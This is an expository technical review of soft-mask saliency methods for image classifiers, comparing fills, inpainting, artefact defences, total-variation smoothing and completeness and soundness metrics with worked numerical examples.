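The method passes a binary mask through the network along with the picture. Before each filter layer, it blanks the hidden region, then fills a narrow band just inside the region's edge. Each hidden cell next to the edge receives the average of its visible neighbours, so a cell between values of 0.4 and 0.6 gets 0.5. The method repeats this step until the band is as wide as the filter. After the layer runs, an output cell counts as visible if any of its input cells was visible. Near the end, where the network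 averages over the whole grid, the method rescales the result to make up for the missing cells.

A ResNet-50 with layer masking still classified over 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly when half of the 16-by-16 patches were removed at random. Its average accuracy over all amounts of removal was 0.58, compared with 0.24 when the removed patches were filled with grey and 0.18 when they were filled with black. With black patches, average accuracy was higher when they covered the most important regions first (0.34) than when they were scattered at random. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to scattered squares looking more like a maze.

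In their ablation study, average accuracy across several ways of dividing the picture was 0.44 with grey patches and 0.56 with layer masking. It fell to 0.45 when they padded the edge with zeros instead of neighbouring values. More than nine tenths of the gain over grey therefore depends on the narrow band of neighbouring values. This band is itself a fill, though a very local one that the method renews at every layer.

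Layer masking also reveals less about the hidden object through the mask's shape. A black patch in the shape of sunglasses can itself suggest sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi masked objects exactly along their outlines, then cut each mask into quarters and moved the quarters to opposite corners, which hides the same area but destroys the shape. Of the methods compared, layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with the intact outline and the highest with the scrambled one, so the network got the least help from the shape. They define the method for binary masks, so it can't be used directly in a search over soft ones.

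### Chang and colleagues' counterfactual infilling

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, kept the idea of a learned mask but changed what it compares. Their method asks how the classifier would respond if the hidden region held something else that could plausibly be there. In principle, the answer is an average over all possible contents:

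P(class | visible pixels) = average of P(class | visible pixels, hidden pixels),

with each possible content weighted by how likely it is given the visible pixels. Suppose that a hidden area beside a lawn contains more grass with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3. If the classifier gives "dog" 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, the average is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. Nobody can list every possible content, so an inpainting model stands in for the weights.

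An inpainter needs each pixel marked as either missing or present, and a half-faded pixel is neither. Chang and colleagues therefore made each mask binary and learned the *probability* of keeping each pixel. Their method, FIDO (short for "fill-in the dropout region"), looks for a sufficient region as follows.

1. The program stores a probability θ(u) for each cell of a 56-by-56 grid, starting at 0.5, and enlarges the grid to the size of the picture.
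2. It draws a batch of binary masks, keeping each pixel u with probability θ(u), independently of the others. This is a Bernoulli distribution over masks.
3. The inpainter completes the picture for each mask.
4. The classifier receives the composites and returns the class probability p, which the program converts to log-odds, log p − log(1 − p).
5. The loss is λ times the number of kept pixels minus the log-odds, averaged over the batch, plus a small smoothness penalty.
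6. Adam updates the probabilities. After 300 batches, or about a minute on one graphics processor, the grid of θ values is the soft mask.

A value of 0.8 in this mask means that the pixel was kept in 80 per cent of the draws. The size penalties in the published formulas seem to be the wrong way round. In the published composite, a mask value of 1 keeps a pixel. Under that convention, the preservation formula penalizes removed pixels, so keeping the whole picture would incur no size penalty.

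Step 6 needs a derivative, and a random yes-or-no draw doesn't have one. Chang and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation called the Concrete distribution. The program draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and computes

m = sigmoid( [log(θ/(1 − θ)) + log(r/(1 − r))] / T ),

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and T, the temperature, is 0.1. With θ = 0.7, a draw of r = 0.4 gives a mask value of 0.99 and a draw of r = 0.2 gives 0.005. The value is above one half whenever r is above 0.3, which happens 70 per cent of the time. The result is almost binary but varies smoothly with θ. Its derivatives are only approximately right for the true binary draw.

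Chang and colleagues compared six ways of filling the hidden pixels on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They mainly used Dabkowski and Gal's saliency metric, for which they cropped each picture to the tightest box around the mask, enlarged the crop and gave it to the classifier. The metric is the logarithm of the box's share of the picture, with shares below 0.05 counted as 0.05, minus the logarithm of the class probability, and lower is better.

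| Method | Saliency metric | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO, average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| FIDO, blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| FIDO, noise | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| FIDO, average of nearby visible pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| FIDO, simpler inpainter | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| FIDO, strongest inpainter | −0.021 | 57.0% |
| Dabkowski and Gal's mask network | 0.076 | 47.8% |
| Box covering the central half of the picture | 0.414 | 46.9% |

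DeepFill, the strongest inpainter, gave the best saliency metric and the worst localisation of the six fills. Even a box in the centre of every picture located objects better. Chang and colleagues reply that their masks mark small areas and useful context, so they needn't match the large boxes that people drew around objects. In a photograph of a fish, for instance, the mask included part of the surrounding net. This is fair, but it weakens their finding that DeepFill produced the fewest artefacts. They measured artefacts by how much of the mask lay outside the human box, which would count the net as an artefact too.

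They also checked whether adding an inpainter to Fong and Vedaldi's search would produce the same improvement. A continuous mask needs a cut-off before the inpainter can use it, and the results depended heavily on which cut-off was chosen. On 1,000 photographs, the saliency metric, where lower is better, was 0.535 with a cut-off of 0.3 but 1.272 with 0.2. FIDO scored 0.763 with blur and −0.092 with DeepFill, so the improvement required both the binary draws and the inpainter.

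### Inpainting and the two objectives

Chang and colleagues used preservation for most of their experiments because deletion produced more artefacts. They suspected that deletion is too easy because raising the probability of any of the other 999 classes lowers the target's. Agarwal and Nguyen used the same inpainter, DeepFill, but favoured deletion. Preservation leaves a piece of the object and requires DeepFill to invent the background, which it wasn't trained to do. In their bird photographs, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. Deletion requires DeepFill to replace an object with more of the surrounding background, which is much closer to its training.

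The pasted feathers may also help explain why FIDO's masks are so small. If the inpainter copies parts of the bird into the hidden area, the classifier receives more evidence than the mask kept, so a small region can look sufficient only because the inpainter has duplicated its contents.

Agarwal and Nguyen added DeepFill to LIME, to occlusion with a sliding grey square, and to their own mask search, MP2. MP2 simplifies Fong and Vedaldi's deletion search by dropping the size and smoothness penalties and the jitter. It starts from the intact picture and removes two more cells of a 28-by-28 grid at each step until the class probability falls to chance.

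| Method | Localisation error, usual fill | Localisation error, inpainted | Deletion score, usual fill | Deletion score, inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

Inpainting helped every time, but the gains were modest. Fong and Vedaldi's original search had a localisation error of 29.35 per cent in the same test, so nearly all of MP2's improvement there came from its simpler search. The inpainter made more difference to the deletion score. Agarwal and Nguyen write that inpainted MP2 beat every other method on that score, but inpainted LIME did better in their own figures.

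The clearer benefit of inpainting was that LIME's maps changed less from one random batch to the next. About a fifth of LIME's greyed-out pictures were classified as "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom), whatever they originally showed. With inpainting, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes. Phang and colleagues later found that infilling helped mask networks little.

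### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, have since made inpainting far more realistic. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses one, Stable Diffusion, to test saliency maps. The method repaints the patches that a map ranks highest and steers the new content towards the class that the classifier ranked second. It has to repaint whole patches because the model works poorly on scattered single pixels, and it avoids classes that the model can't draw. It repaints at most half of the image, because beyond that the model often just adds another object.

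Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, use a related kind of model, but they fix the region in advance and use the classifier's signal to guide the inpainting towards content that changes the decision. The fill is therefore part of the explanation and is not meant to be neutral.

A realistic inpainter can still restore what the mask removed. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's example, a dog's snout is hidden, and the most likely completion is another snout. *Inpainting Insights* (2026), which adds the LaMa inpainting network to LIME, widens each hidden region by an adjustable margin, because a leftover rim of an object can cause the network to draw the object again. Widening the region wouldn't help with the snout, since the rest of the dog is still visible.

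### Should the fill look natural?

Classifiers are trained on photographs, so their behaviour on half-grey pictures is more or less accidental. Chang and colleagues therefore consider any explanation that relies on such pictures unsatisfactory, and favour natural-looking fills. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) makes the same argument and cites medical work that replaces lesions with realistic healthy tissue. Chang and colleagues concede that their method can be no better than its inpainter, but they expect it to improve as generative models do.

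Picard and colleagues object that the explanation then depends on two models. They use the well-known example of a classifier that separates huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Suppose its score is the share of the picture covered by snow. A photograph that is three quarters snow and one quarter dog then has an original score of 0.75.

| Quarter removed | Score with grey fill | Score with inpainting |
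|---|---|---|
| One quarter of snow | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The dog | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The unnatural grey fill correctly shows that the classifier uses the snow and ignores the dog. The inpainter replaces snow with more snow, so the snow appears not to matter. It also replaces the dog with snow. Picard and colleagues also show two very different masks, one of them random, from which a diffusion model reconstructs almost the same picture. Any test based on the classifier's response to these reconstructions would give the two masks nearly the same score.

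Better generative models won't fix this, because the more accurately an inpainter predicts hidden content from its surroundings, the more reliably it puts the evidence back. Whether that is a fault depends on what the explanation is meant to measure. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), which studies recordings of movement and of the heart's electrical activity, found that a generative model could rebuild one hidden heart signal almost perfectly from the others. Hiding that signal removed almost no information, so a low importance was correct as a measure of what the signal added to the rest, but it would be wrong as a measure of whether the classifier used it. People usually want soft masks to show what the classifier used, so inpainting is a risky default when the hidden region is easy to predict.

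*MotionBench-XAI* recommends checking how well a generative fill predicts hidden data before using it, and using a standard fill if it predicts poorly. Picard and colleagues would rather avoid fills that depend on the picture. They measured how much information each of eleven fills removed and how far it moved the picture from the network's training data. They found that fills that removed more information also moved the picture further from that data.

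They instead make a separate fill for each classifier. A search starts from the average frequency content of the training photographs and adjusts an image to bring the features entering the network's last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the image is nearly empty to that network. The images for nine networks looked very different, so no single picture was empty for all of them. In their measurements, this fill offered a better balance than the standard ones. They developed it for testing saliency maps and only suggest that methods for building those maps could use it too. A soft mask would place pieces of the fill next to pieces of a photograph, and edges can form there even if the fill is empty on its own.

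## Artefacts: masks that fool the classifier

A mask search can arrange the edges and changes of tone between kept and removed pixels into a pattern that the classifier responds to. Such a pattern is an artefact because it changes the output by creating misleading input rather than by hiding or showing evidence.

In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) searched for a mask that preserved the class of a barn photograph, without constraining the mask's smoothness. The resulting composite contained an artificial barn made of edges that were not in the photograph.

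An artefact is easy to confuse with a surprising but true explanation. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) describes a network that labelled a lemon as a golf ball because of the grass behind it. A mask that marked the grass would be correct, even though it would look like an artefact. Changing the marked region in some other way helps tell the two apart. If the classifier relies on the grass, blurring it, painting over it or cropping it out should all affect the output. An artefact depends on an exact pattern, so its effect tends to vanish when the pattern or the fill changes.

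The mask on the spoon in the "chocolate sauce" photograph passed a test of this kind, since perturbing the spoon by hand also suppressed the class. Fong and Vedaldi also ran a larger test on 5,000 photographs. They blurred their finished masks, thresholded them to make them binary, and applied them with a constant, a noise and a blur fill. The class probability fell quickly with all three fills, although the search had used only blur. Most of the masks therefore marked regions that mattered, though an average can't rule out artefacts in some of them.

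Kolek and colleagues propose measuring artefacts directly with a hallucination score, which is the number of edge pixels that appear in the masked image but not in the original, divided by the number of edge pixels in the original. On 500 ImageNet photographs, masks without smoothness constraints scored extremely high, and very smooth masks scored almost zero. The score counts new edges whether or not the classifier responds to them, and it could miss a pattern too faint for the edge detector.

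### A cup, a pole and a tabby cat

Fong and Vedaldi published the first examples of these artefacts in learned masks. They searched for a mask that would stop GoogLeNet from recognising a cup, using the constant, noise and blur fills jointly. The mask stopped the network from recognising it by adding highly structured swirls along the rim, without covering the cup. In a photograph of a pole against the sky, a search with a constant fill left the pole in place and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. The settings printed with both pictures include a total-variation penalty, so that penalty alone didn't prevent artefacts.

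Dabkowski and Gal multiplied a photograph of a cat by a mask that moved the removed pixels towards zero. The edited photograph looked almost the same as the original, but the classifier, which had been highly confident of "tabby cat", no longer predicted that class. The mask is useless as a saliency map because it changes the prediction without removing the cat.

### Why a free mask resembles an attack

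An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to an image that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. The attacker computes the derivative of the output with respect to every pixel, shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that favours the wrong answer, and repeats. A mask search follows the same procedure, except that it can only move pixels towards the fill. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) explain in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* that optimising a network's input without constraints quickly leads to images unlike any in its training data, on which its behaviour is unpredictable.

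A linear score shows how little such a search needs to change. Suppose a picture has 50,176 pixels and each one, compared with the fill, randomly raises or lowers the score by 0.01. About half, or 25,088, raise it. The size penalty is the total amount removed, the sum of 1 − m.

| Edit | Size cost | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Dim every positive pixel by 2% | 502 | −5.02 |
| Remove 502 scattered positive pixels completely | 502 | −5.02 |
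| Remove one patch of 2,509 pixels | 2,509 | typically 0.5 up or down |
| Remove the whole picture | 50,176 | typically 2.2 up or down |

The patch has so little effect because its positive and negative pixels mostly cancel. A sum of N random signs is typically about as large as the square root of N, so 2,509 pixels change the score by about 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. Dimming only the positive pixels avoids this cancellation and lowers the score by 0.01 per unit of size, about 50 times as much per unit as the patch typically does. Dimming them by 2 per cent would be hard to see, yet it has about twice the effect of removing the whole picture.

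The problem remains if we add a real object to the example. If a dog covered 2,509 pixels and every one of them raised the score, removing it would lower the score by 25.09 and add 2,509 to the size penalty. The score would fall by 0.01 per unit of penalty, the same rate as for the scattered pixels. The size penalty depends only on how much a mask removes, not on where, so it doesn't steer the search towards the dog.

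In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Wagner, Köhler and colleagues took a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, and searched for a mask that preserved "limousine". The network classified the resulting masked image as a limousine with a probability of 1. The mask for "agama" was also suspicious when the search had no defence against artefacts. It kept far fewer pixels than a mask found with a defence, and Wagner and colleagues assume that the search had added structure of its own. Artefacts can therefore also affect a mask for the correct class, where the label gives no sign of them.

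Masks can also help detect attacks. Fong and Vedaldi found that masks computed for attacked photographs differed enough from normal ones for a second network to tell attacked from clean photographs with 93.6 per cent accuracy. Applying the mask to an attacked photograph restored the classifier's original top label in 41 per cent of 5,000 cases, presumably because the blur destroyed part of the attacker's pattern.

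### Jitter, random fills and augmentation

The most common defence is to make the mask smooth or coarse. Other defences leave its shape free but make precise patterns unreliable during the search. Fong and Vedaldi's jitter, for instance, shifts the picture relative to the mask by a few pixels at each step. In the linear example, if a finished mask shifts sideways by one pixel, the dimmed positions fall on positive and negative pixels alike, and the score typically changes by only 0.03 instead of 5.

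A search that includes the shifts from the start can do better. If the mask may shift by 0, 1, 2 or 3 pixels along a row with equal probability, the search can dim the positions whose average contribution over the four shifts is positive. These make up about 31 per cent of the positions, and dimming them lowers the average score by 0.006 per unit of size, which is less than 0.01 but still about 30 times the typical rate for the patch. Jitter therefore removes patterns that work in only one alignment, but not those that work across several. Larger shifts would leave fewer such patterns but would blur the position of real evidence.

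Random fills make it harder for a search to exploit one particular colour, but Dabkowski and Gal expected a random colour with noise to make a reliable artefact only "slightly harder" to produce. The linear example suggests why. When a score is linear, its average over many random fills equals its score with the average fill, so a search that minimises the average score will find the same mask as it would with that fixed fill. Any protection has to come from a real network's nonlinearity. The swirls on the cup also appeared in a search that used three fills. Researchers still use random fills together with other defences. For example, *EXP-CAM* (2025) replaces everything outside the mask with random noise and penalises any change of label, but it also penalises total variation.

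Augmentation changes the composite as a whole. Trędowicz and colleagues use no smoothness penalty in SEAMS, and their mask has a separate value for every pixel. At each step, the program builds four composites, each with a new distractor and a new blur width. It crops each composite to between a quarter and all of its area, rotates it by up to 25 degrees and changes its brightness. It also flips the composite half of the time and blurs it slightly half of the time. Unlike jitter, these changes keep the mask aligned with the picture, but they alter the grid of pixels that the network receives. Very fine patterns should rarely survive the resampling and blur.

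The search still optimises an average over known changes, so it could find a pattern that survives most of them. Some evidence suggests that the masks don't depend entirely on the composites used in the search. When Trędowicz and colleagues kept the 10 per cent of pixels ranked highest and interpolated the rest, a vision transformer gave the class an average probability of 74 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the best competing method. However, even randomly scattered pixels do fairly well in this test, and Trędowicz and colleagues describe a mask as sufficient only together with the composite that the search used.

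### Filtering the gradient

Wagner and colleagues looked for a defence that needs neither a smooth mask nor any settings to tune. Their idea is that a composite should not contain features that the original photograph lacked. A neuron, one of a network's small computing units, often responds to a particular feature at a particular place, and its activation is the number it outputs. If a neuron's activation on the original is h(original), and this is positive or zero, then its activation on the composite should satisfy

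0 ≤ h(composite) ≤ h(original).

For negative activations, the inequalities are reversed. The program enforces the rule during backpropagation and leaves the classifier's forward computation unchanged. If a neuron has an activation of 0.8 on the photograph and 0.5 on the composite, the derivative passes through unchanged. If the composite raises the activation to 1.1, the program sets the derivative to zero, so the search gets no signal to exploit this neuron. If a neuron has zero activation on the photograph, the program sets its derivative to zero whenever the composite activates it.

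To test the filter, Wagner and colleagues took 1,000 photographs that four networks classified with high confidence and searched for masks that would produce the class each network considered least likely. The searches started from pure fill and had no size penalty. They always succeeded on all four networks without the filter, but with it they succeeded for 0.2 per cent of the photographs on one network and for none on the other three. Searches that started from a black image gave nearly the same result.

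The filter also allowed separate mask values for each colour channel. Wagner and colleagues found that these masks kept the yellow of school buses but often lost the original colour of minivans. To check this difference without masks, they swapped the colour channels in whole photographs. Only 8.3 per cent of the school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3 per cent of the minivans.

The test on unlikely classes shows that the filter makes it hard to create evidence, but not that it prevents a faint pattern from destroying evidence, because any activation can still fall to zero under the rule. A linear score has no neurons between pixels and output, so the filter would not affect the 2 per cent dimming. This matters because Wagner and colleagues preferred the deletion objective. Their masks reached a deletion score of 0.064 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.108 for RISE, but the test used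 the same grey fill as the search, so an artefact would score as well as a good explanation. The masks also had a grid-like pattern, partly outside the object, which Wagner and colleagues did not explain.

Kolek and colleagues' method, ShearletX, avoids new edges in a different way. It first rewrites the photograph as a sum of shearlets, which are elongated ripples of different sizes, positions and directions. The mask then weakens or removes individual shearlets instead of pixels, so the explanation is a picture made of selected edges and textures instead of a map with one value per pixel. Kolek and colleagues prove that this can't create new edges in an idealised image with unlimited resolution, and they measured few new edges in real photographs. The proof covers only edges, though, and a network may also respond to changes in colour or texture.

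### Should a search exclude artefacts?

All these defences assume that artefacts don't belong in an explanation. Fong and Vedaldi argue for this as follows.

1. An explanation should describe how a classifier behaves under normal operating conditions.
2. Images that contain artefacts almost never occur under those conditions.
3. A mask that depends on an artefact therefore doesn't explain the classifier's normal behaviour, and the search should avoid it.

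They agree that artefacts reveal something about a network, but treat them as a separate subject. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) reach the opposite conclusion about masks that look meaningless.

1. An explanation should report what the classifier uses, whether or not it makes sense to people.
2. Some classifiers rely on patterns that look meaningless to people.
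3. A method that favours sensible-looking masks therefore hides this reliance and may lead users to trust a classifier that they shouldn't.

The two opening premises are compatible, since what a classifier uses on ordinary photographs is part of its normal behaviour. The classifier would almost never receive an artefact image in normal use, but the same is true of every composite, including a photograph with a grey hole in it. Rarity alone therefore can't justify excluding swirls while accepting holes. Fong and Vedaldi require an explanation to generalise, which is a better reason to exclude swirls. Many different ways of hiding a dog give a similar result, whereas the swirls work only in one precise form.

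The dispute is therefore about whether classifiers really rely on patterns that look meaningless. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, which they define as finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image with no meaningful content. They tested it mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Their program repeatedly found the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least and replaced it with the average colour, until only 5 per cent of the pixels, about 51, were left. They then measured how accurately networks classified these remnants, and trained new networks on the remnants alone. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for three types of convolutional network.

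| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Full | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Full | Random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

The original networks classified the selected pixels almost as accurately as full images, and with slightly more confidence. Four people classified 100 of these pixel subsets with 19.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent expected from guessing.

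Carter and colleagues distinguish this from an adversarial attack because the kept pixels are unmodified. The result could still be an artefact, since the program has replaced the other 95 per cent of the image. The same effect occurs in the linear example. Keeping 2,509 positive pixels, 5 per cent of the picture, gives a score of 25.09, while the whole picture typically scores within a few points of zero. The kept pixels also contribute to the full picture's score, but the selection leaves out the negative pixels that cancel them there.

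Wagner and colleagues' test on unlikely classes supports this objection. Without the filter, their searches found a mask for the least likely class every time. Those masks could dim pixels by any amount and had no size penalty, so the test doesn't show that 5 per cent of the pixels, left unmodified, would be enough for any label. But if a search can find support for almost any label, finding it for the correct one doesn't show what the network used. The pixels Carter and colleagues selected also transferred badly to other networks. Those selected with one ResNet18 gave 94.8 per cent accuracy on that network, but only 25.8 per cent on another ResNet18 trained on the same data from a different random start. They conclude that the data contain many patterns and that each network learns its own, but an artefact that exploits the quirks of one network would also transfer badly.

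Their main reply to the charge of artefacts is the retraining experiment. New networks trained and tested only on selected pixels reached 92.5 to 95.0 per cent accuracy, so these pixels contain patterns that generalise to new images. But the first network chose the pixels to support its own prediction, and the second network may be able to infer that prediction from their arrangement. The new networks' accuracies are close to those of the original networks, as one would expect if this happened. Training on random pixels, which avoids the problem because no network chose them, still gave 50 to 54 per cent accuracy. A few scattered pixels therefore do carry real information about the class, but much less than the results for selected pixels suggest.

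Carter and colleagues found further signs that the problem also affects unmasked images. The networks needed fewer pixels to reach a given confidence on images they misclassified than on images they classified correctly, even though they were less confident about the misclassified images when shown in full. Training with a random fifth of the pixels set to zero increased the number of pixels needed. It also raised ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images, such as noisy or blurred ones, from 75.1 to 80.4 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by one point. This fits their view that the original networks relied on fragile patterns, but training with missing pixels may also help with corrupted images for other reasons.

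Their results on ImageNet include some clearer cases. The Inception v3 network needed an average of only 9 per cent of a photograph to reach 90 per cent confidence, and the pixels were often near the borders. For "pizza" they followed the edge of the plate and the table, and for "giant panda" they included bamboo. A researcher could test whether the network relies on these objects by removing the bamboo or photographing another dish on the same plate, but couldn't do the same with fifty-one scattered pixels, which don't form a recognisable object. If a network does rely on a pattern that fine, blurring or shifting the mask would destroy the pattern's effect just as it destroys an artefact's, so a defence against artefacts can also remove a true explanation.

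## Smoothness constraints and how they change the mask

Jitter, random fills and gradient filters leave the mask free to take any shape. Most soft-mask methods also restrict the shape by keeping neighbouring mask values similar. This blocks many artefacts, because the patterns that fool a classifier tend to need mask values that change often or sharply between adjacent pixels. The constraint also stops the mask from following real evidence that is thin or finely detailed.

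### Total variation

Total variation (TV) measures how much a mask changes from pixel to pixel. Fong and Vedaldi define it as

TV(m) = sum of |m(u) − m(v)|^β,

where u and v run over all pairs of pixels that touch horizontally or vertically. The search multiplies this sum by a weight and adds it to the objective. With an exponent β of 1 the penalty is absolute TV, and with 2 it is squared TV, the version in Dabkowski and Gal's objective. Fong and Vedaldi normally set β to 3.

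Two neighbours that differ by 1 add 1 to the sum whatever the exponent. Smaller differences shrink when squared or cubed, so the exponent matters most for faint patterns. In the linear-score example, each of 50,176 pixels randomly raises or lowers the score by 0.01, and dimming all the pixels that raise it by 2 per cent lowers the score by about 5. The image has 99,904 neighbouring pairs, and in about half of them one pixel raises the score and the other lowers it. Dimming creates a difference of 0.02 in each of these mixed pairs, so the absolute TV is about 49,952 × 0.02 ≈ 1,000.

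| Edit | Absolute TV | Squared TV | Cubed TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim every positive pixel by 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Remove 502 scattered positive pixels completely | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Remove one patch of 50 by 50 pixels | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Suppose that each removed pixel adds a penalty of 0.005 and that TV has a weight of 0.003. With absolute TV, the dimming adds penalties of 2.5 for size and 3.0 for TV. The total of 5.5 is more than the 5.0 that dimming takes off the score, so the search leaves the pattern alone, apart from small clusters of positive pixels that happen to lie together. With squared TV, the TV penalty falls to 0.06 and the dimming is worthwhile. If the patch were a dog whose 2,500 pixels all raised the score, removing it would lower the score by 25 and add penalties of 12.5 for size and 0.6 for TV, so removal would be worthwhile with either form of TV. Absolute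 TV therefore separates the dog from the pattern, which the size penalty alone couldn't do.

Raising the weight on squared TV makes the dimming pattern fainter but doesn't eliminate it. As the dimming gets fainter, its benefit shrinks in proportion, but the squared penalty shrinks faster, so the benefit of a faint enough pattern always exceeds its penalty.

The exponent also affects the edges of the mask. A drop from 1 to 0 adds 1 to absolute TV whether it happens in one step or ten. Spread over ten equal steps, it adds only 0.1 to squared TV and 0.01 to cubed TV, so higher exponents favour soft edges.

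Even sharp artefacts can survive if the smoothness penalty has a low weight. The marks in the sky beside the pole appeared with Fong and Vedaldi's standard weight of 0.01. At that weight, twenty full-strength edges between neighbouring mask values add only 0.2 to the loss, and a search can more than offset this by pushing a class's probability from 0.9 to near zero.

### Low-resolution masks

Giving the search fewer values to adjust also smooths the mask. Each value in Fong and Vedaldi's 28-by-28 grid controls a block of about 8 by 8 pixels. In the linear example, a block of 64 pixels holds roughly as many positive pixels as negative ones, and their contributions mostly cancel. If the search can only dim whole blocks by 2 per cent, its best option is to dim those with a positive total, which lowers the score by about 0.5 instead of 5. Removing a dog whose pixels all raise the score would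 work as well as before, except in blocks that straddle the dog's outline.

Most methods interpolate or blur between the grid values when they enlarge the mask, so the blocks don't show. Fong and colleagues' 2019 method instead uses a max-convolution to produce smooth masks.

### Sensitivity to the settings

The right amount of smoothing depends on the task. When Fong and Vedaldi measured how well their masks located objects, they lowered the exponent from 3 to 2 and raised the size weight tenfold. They also searched for masks that suppressed the five most probable classes together. In the pointing game, on about 20,000 photographs of everyday scenes, the strongest point of the mask landed on the right object 37.5 per cent of the time. Always choosing the image centre scored 27.9 per cent, and blurring one small disc at a time scored 45.4 per cent.

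They noticed that the masks often missed very small objects, and they attributed this to the size and TV penalties. The penalties may not be the only cause. If the TV weight stayed at 0.01, fully removing one grid cell would add only about 0.04 to the loss. That would prevent the removal only if the class probability was already low, as it may be for a small object among larger ones. The coarse grid could also contribute, since an object smaller than a cell can't have its own mask value.

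*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) tested how much explanations change with their settings. The study ran Fong and Vedaldi's search on 1,735 photographs and four classifiers, varying the width of the blur, the number of steps and the random seed that determined the starting mask. The average insertion score varied 16.6 times as much with the blur, and 74 times as much with the number of steps, as it did with the seed. The step counts ranged from 10 to 450, so the figure of 74 partly reflects unfinished searches. The averages understate the effect of the seed, because individual masks changed with the seed while the mean score over all the photographs hardly moved.

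Bansal and colleagues found that a wider blur made the masks noisier and more scattered for an ordinary ResNet-50, but smoother and more compact for one trained to resist adversarial attacks. Their results show that the method is sensitive to its settings, but they don't measure the effect of smoothing the mask, because the study didn't vary the TV or size weights.

### Completeness and soundness

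In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) vary the TV weight and propose a new reason for smoothing. They borrow the ideas of completeness and soundness from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove a false one. Here the statement is that the classifier gives picture x the label a. Its degree of truth is f, the probability the classifier gives that label on the whole picture, and the mask for the label serves as the proof.

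The strength of the proof is g, the mask's insertion score for that label on a grey canvas. The two scores are then

completeness = g / f, or 1 if that is smaller,

soundness = f / g, or 1 if that is smaller.

Completeness is low if the mask fails to support a label to which the classifier assigns high probability. Soundness is low if the mask raises a label's probability above its original value. Gupta and colleagues compute masks for all labels, take the worst score for each picture and average these scores over the pictures.

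For one photograph, the classifier gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. The researchers searched for masks with two total variation (TV) weights.

| | Desk | Desktop computer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on the whole picture | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Insertion score, TV weight 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Insertion score, TV weight 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

The mask with weaker smoothing has a better insertion score for "desk", but it also more than doubles the classifier's probability for "desktop computer". Its soundness for that label is therefore only about 0.45, compared with about 0.9 for the smoother mask.

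Masks can also support labels to which the classifier assigns almost no probability. Gupta and colleagues show CIFAR-10 pictures of a ship and a bird that a network classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.99. The network gave "cat" for the ship and "frog" for the bird a probability of at most 0.00001. With a TV penalty, the masks for the correct labels reached insertion scores of about 0.94 and 0.90, but the mask for "cat" still reached about 0.18 and the one for "frog" 0.71.

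The CIFAR-10 search was repeated with four total-variation (TV) weights to see whether more smoothing would help. One evaluation used the two most probable labels for each of 1,600 pictures. Another used the worst of all ten labels and averaged the probability only over the range where 20 to 60 per cent of the pixels were visible.

| TV weight | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, top two labels | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
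| Soundness, top two labels | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Completeness, all ten labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Soundness, all ten labels | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Smoothing improves soundness but reduces completeness somewhat. The last row is worse than it looks because the lowest possible soundness is 0.1. Gupta and colleagues count any f below 0.1 as 0.1 so that tiny probabilities don't dominate the ratio. A mask gets the lowest score when it raises a nearly impossible label to near certainty. Without smoothing, this happened for at least one wrong label in almost every picture. Even with the largest TV weight, the score of 0.19 means that the most successful wrong label typically reached a probability of about one half.

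Results were better on larger pictures. The search used one mask value per 4-by-4-pixel block on 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Map | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Mask, TV weight 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Same, TV weight 0.001 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Same, TV weight 0.01, one value per pixel | 0.86 | 0.58 |
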